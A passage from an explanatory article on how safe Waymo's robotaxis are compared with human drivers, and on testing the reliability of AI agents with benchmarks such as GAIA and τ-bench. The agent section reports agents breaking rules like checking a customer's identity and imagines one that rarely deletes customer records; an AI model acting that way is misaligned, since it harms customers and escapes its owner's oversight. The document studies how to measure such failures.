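The two benchmarks nearly agree in Phoenix and Los Angeles, but in San Francisco Waymo's is more than three times as high. The weighting probably explains most of the gap, because crowded city streets have more crashes per mile than suburbs. Waymo is right to weight its benchmark, because its cars should be compared with people driving in the same places. But with the benchmark in the last column, the reduction falls from 90% to 64% in San Francisco and from 82% to about two-thirds across the four cities. Waymo's cars do better than people on either benchmark, but how much better is less certain.

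Teoh and colleagues also compared crashes of all kinds between 2021 and 2024. Companies had to report many more trivial incidents than people report to the police, such as a car scraping its underside while entering a car park. The researchers read reports of 736 crashes involving several companies' self-driving cars and judged whether a reasonable person would have reported each one to the police. They kept 22%, including doubtful cases.

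Waymo's driverless cars had 64 of these crashes in about 50 million miles, or 1.28 per million miles. The rate for human drivers was 4.06, so Waymo's was 68% lower. It was lower than the human rate by 76% in Phoenix, 71% in Los Angeles and 35% in San Francisco.

In Austin the crash rate was 3% higher, or 4% according to IIHS's summary of the study, *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026). That figure is based on only two crashes in little more than half a million miles, so the true rate could be anywhere from about 0.4 to 13 per million miles. We can therefore learn almost nothing from it about whether the cars drove worse there.

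The study gives useful support to Waymo's claims because IIHS chose its own method. But it relied on Waymo's published mileage and on crash reports that Waymo wrote. No other company publishes its driverless mileage, so the researchers couldn't calculate crash rates for Waymo's competitors.

Some critics object that Waymo compares new cars full of sensors with an average fleet that includes old cars and distracted drivers. According to Infobae's *Los carros Waymo sin conductor de Google lograron 82% menos accidentes* (2026), they think the results mainly show the value of automatic emergency braking. Waymo answers with a study of insurance claims over 25 million miles, in which its cars had 90% fewer bodily injury claims than cars from model years 2018 to 2021 and 92% fewer than cars in general. If the study is right, the age of the cars explains very little of the difference. But the study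 did not separate out distracted or drunk drivers. Teoh and colleagues point out that a car can crash less often than people do and still be less safe than a careful driver.

Another reason for caution is that robotaxis often drive empty. Nearly half of the 64 Waymo cars that crashed had nobody inside, and the crashes of empty cars were much less likely to injure anyone. Empty cars lower the injury rate even if the driving is no better, although they can't explain why the cars had fewer crashes of all kinds.

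### Failures that crash rates leave out

Phil Koopman, a safety specialist at Carnegie Mellon University, argues that overall safety statistics can work as public relations, Infobae reports. He says they play down unusual cases, minor incidents and embarrassing traffic jams. Waymo's crash rates leave out some important failures, though that doesn't make the rates wrong.

*Human drivers keep crashing into Waymos*, an article in the newsletter Understanding AI, describes one such failure from October 2025. A routing error sent a Waymo car onto a freeway near the Golden Gate Bridge, although Waymo had not cleared that car for freeways. The car stopped in the right-hand lane, on a stretch with no shoulder. A little over two minutes later, an SUV tried to go round it and hit a pickup truck, which crashed through a railing and fell more than 15 feet onto the road below. Two people complained of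 back pain.

The Waymo car had left its operating envelope and contributed to a serious crash, but it made no contact. Waymo's comparison includes only crashes in which its own car hits something or is hit, and it also excludes freeways. The contact rule makes the comparison fairer, because police records don't count vehicles that made no contact during the crash, but it also leaves this kind of failure out of the data for both groups.

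The Understanding AI article reviewed 78 crashes involving Waymo cars between August 2025 and March 2026 that caused an injury or set off an airbag. In 48 of them, another vehicle hit a Waymo car from behind. Most of the possible mistakes by Waymo's cars involved stopping in the wrong place or for too long. In one case, a teenager got out of a moving car, which ran over his foot and stayed on it for more than eight minutes. The descriptions mostly come from Waymo's own reports, so they are better evidence of what kinds of crashes happen than of who was to blame.

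Waymo suspended freeway rides in May 2026 because of problems in construction zones. Its cars had driven into closed construction zones in Phoenix, but federal data showed no incidents there involving Waymo's cars and freeway construction, according to the Arizona Daily Star. Anyone who looked only at crashes would have missed the defect. Engineers therefore need records of near misses and broken rules too. These are much more common than crashes, so they reveal a problem sooner.

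### Testing AI agents

Developers of AI agents usually rely on benchmarks, which are much smaller than the mileage records car companies can collect. Rabanser and colleagues, whose overall results appeared in the first section, tested 15 models released between early 2024 and mid-2026. They used 165 tasks from GAIA, which requires an assistant to browse the web and work with files, and 26 from τ-bench, in which an agent handles airline customers' requests.

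Each agent attempted every task five times. The researchers also reworded each task in five ways, changed the names and formats that the agent's tools used, and made tools fail 20% of the time. After each attempt, they asked the agent how confident it was. Another AI model judged whether the agent had broken any rules, such as checking a customer's identity, and how much harm this could do. The researchers combined the results into twelve measures, which fall into these groups:

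| What they measured | What they found |
|---|---|
| Whether repeated attempts at a task have the same result | Low for all models, with little improvement |
| Whether repeated attempts take the same steps at the same cost | Agents chose similar actions but in different orders, and costs varied widely |
| Whether agents cope with broken tools and changed formats | Most models already did well |
| Whether agents cope with reworded instructions | Large differences between models, with modest gains in the newest |
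| Whether an agent's confidence matches its success rate | Clear improvement |
| Whether an agent is more confident when it is right | Improvement on τ-bench but not on GAIA |
| Whether agents keep to the rules | Far fewer violations by the newest models |

The two measures of confidence can easily give different results. Suppose an agent gets 70% of its tasks right and outputs a confidence of 70% for every task. Its confidence matches its success rate, but its owner can't use it to tell which tasks to check.

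Larger models were often less consistent than smaller ones. Rabanser and colleagues suggest that larger models have more ways to approach a task and so vary more between attempts. This variation makes an agent's work harder to audit, though it may not matter to an owner who needs only the right answer. They accept that it may be welcome in creative work.

Errors in a test can also distort its count of failures. Other researchers found errors in 24 of τ-bench's original 50 airline tasks, such as wrong answers in the marking key. When the key was wrong, an agent that confidently gave the right answer looked both wrong and overconfident. When Rabanser and colleagues dropped the faulty tasks, the agents' accuracy rose and their confidence matched their results much better.

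The study shows fairly well which abilities were improving, but it covers only two benchmarks, with one set of supporting software for each. The AI judge may have made mistakes. The researchers turned off randomness in the models' word choice where they could. Owners often leave it on, so agents in real use may be less consistent than those tested. The newest models tested were GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.7 and Gemini 3.5 Flash.

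The benchmarks are also far too small to rule out rare disasters. Suppose an agent completed all 26 airline tasks without a serious violation on any of its five attempts. From those 130 clean runs, the rule of three would put the upper bound on its rate of serious violations at 2.3%. But five attempts at one task provide less evidence than attempts at five different tasks. If the agent always behaves the same way on a given task, the test effectively contains only 26 trials, and the bound for new tasks is about 11%. An agent that deletes a customer's records once in 10,000 tasks would almost certainly get a perfect score.

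How much this matters depends on what the agent is allowed to do without approval. Rabanser and colleagues observe that an agent that fails unpredictably on 10% of tasks can still be a useful assistant if a person reviews its work. Without that review, every failure takes effect. An owner who can't show that dangerous actions are rare enough can require approval for them or remove the agent's permission to take them.

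### When evidence goes out of date

Waymo's 271.3 million miles combine driving by many versions of its software and hardware. Waymo pools the miles because dividing them by version would leave too few crashes to judge each one, and researchers often do the same for other safety technology. The pooled record is a reasonable measure of what the service has done so far, but predicting how the next version will behave is harder.

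Waymo's total was a little over 220 million miles at the end of March, according to Waymo (2026), so its cars drove about 50 million miles in the next three months. If a software version is in use for three months and has no fatal crash, the rule of three gives an upper bound of 6 fatal crashes per 100 million miles. This is almost three times the rate for human drivers in Teoh and colleagues' data. To make a stronger safety claim for the new version, Waymo has to assume that this version is at least as safe as the old ones.

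That assumption is often right, because most updates change only part of a system and are meant to improve it. But even a small chance of a serious new fault can matter. Suppose a fleet has one fatal crash per 100 million miles, and an update has a 1% chance of adding a fault that causes one every million miles. On average, the update adds 0.01 crashes per million miles, or one per 100 million, which doubles the expected rate. Driving more miles on the old version would not reduce this added risk.

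A few cars can test the update first. If the fault exists, the chance of driving three million miles without it causing a fatal crash is about 5%. After three million miles without such a crash, the probability that the update contains the fault drops from 1% to about 0.05%. The expected rate of fatal crashes is then only about 5% higher than before the update. A trial like this is good at detecting faults that cause frequent failures, but it would probably miss one that causes a fatal crash every 50 million miles.

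Engineers can also test an update in simulation, without putting anyone at risk. Waymo reconstructed fatal crashes in Chandler, Arizona, and put its software in place of the human drivers. The software avoided every crash when it replaced the driver who had initiated the crash, and 82% when it replaced the other driver. This is encouraging evidence about crashes that people cause, but driverless cars can also fail in new ways. In San Francisco in 2023, a car hit a woman and threw her in front of a Cruise robotaxi. The robotaxi braked, then dragged her about 20 feet as it pulled over. A collection of past human crashes probably wouldn't include that mistake.

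New uses can weaken old evidence even if the software stays the same. The five areas in Waymo's record get little snow, so neither the record nor its human benchmark covers driving in snow. Waymo's newer vehicle, the Ojai, is better equipped for snowy roads, according to the Los Angeles Times, but judging its performance there will require new evidence. Analysts cited by Quartz (2026) say the cars drive only on city roads that Waymo has mapped in advance. Teoh and colleagues warn that their results may not apply to new places or to other companies.

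The human benchmark can change too. If people buy safer cars and crash less often, Waymo's cars could lose part of their advantage even if their own crash rate stays the same. IIHS therefore wants the government to collect crash reports and mileage in a form that researchers can compare quickly. Its president, David Harkey, said the present system "isn't good enough to allow continuous monitoring of a large-scale expansion".

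Evidence about AI agents can go out of date faster than evidence about airliners. Downer's airliners change slowly enough that an old record is still good evidence about a new aircraft, but a company can replace the model behind its agent in an afternoon. The new model may be more capable and still fail on tasks that the old one handled. The databases and tools that an agent uses also change, so Rabanser and colleagues recommend repeating the tests over time even when nobody has altered the agent. The owner can keep using the old test tasks, and every recorded failure is a good test for the new model.
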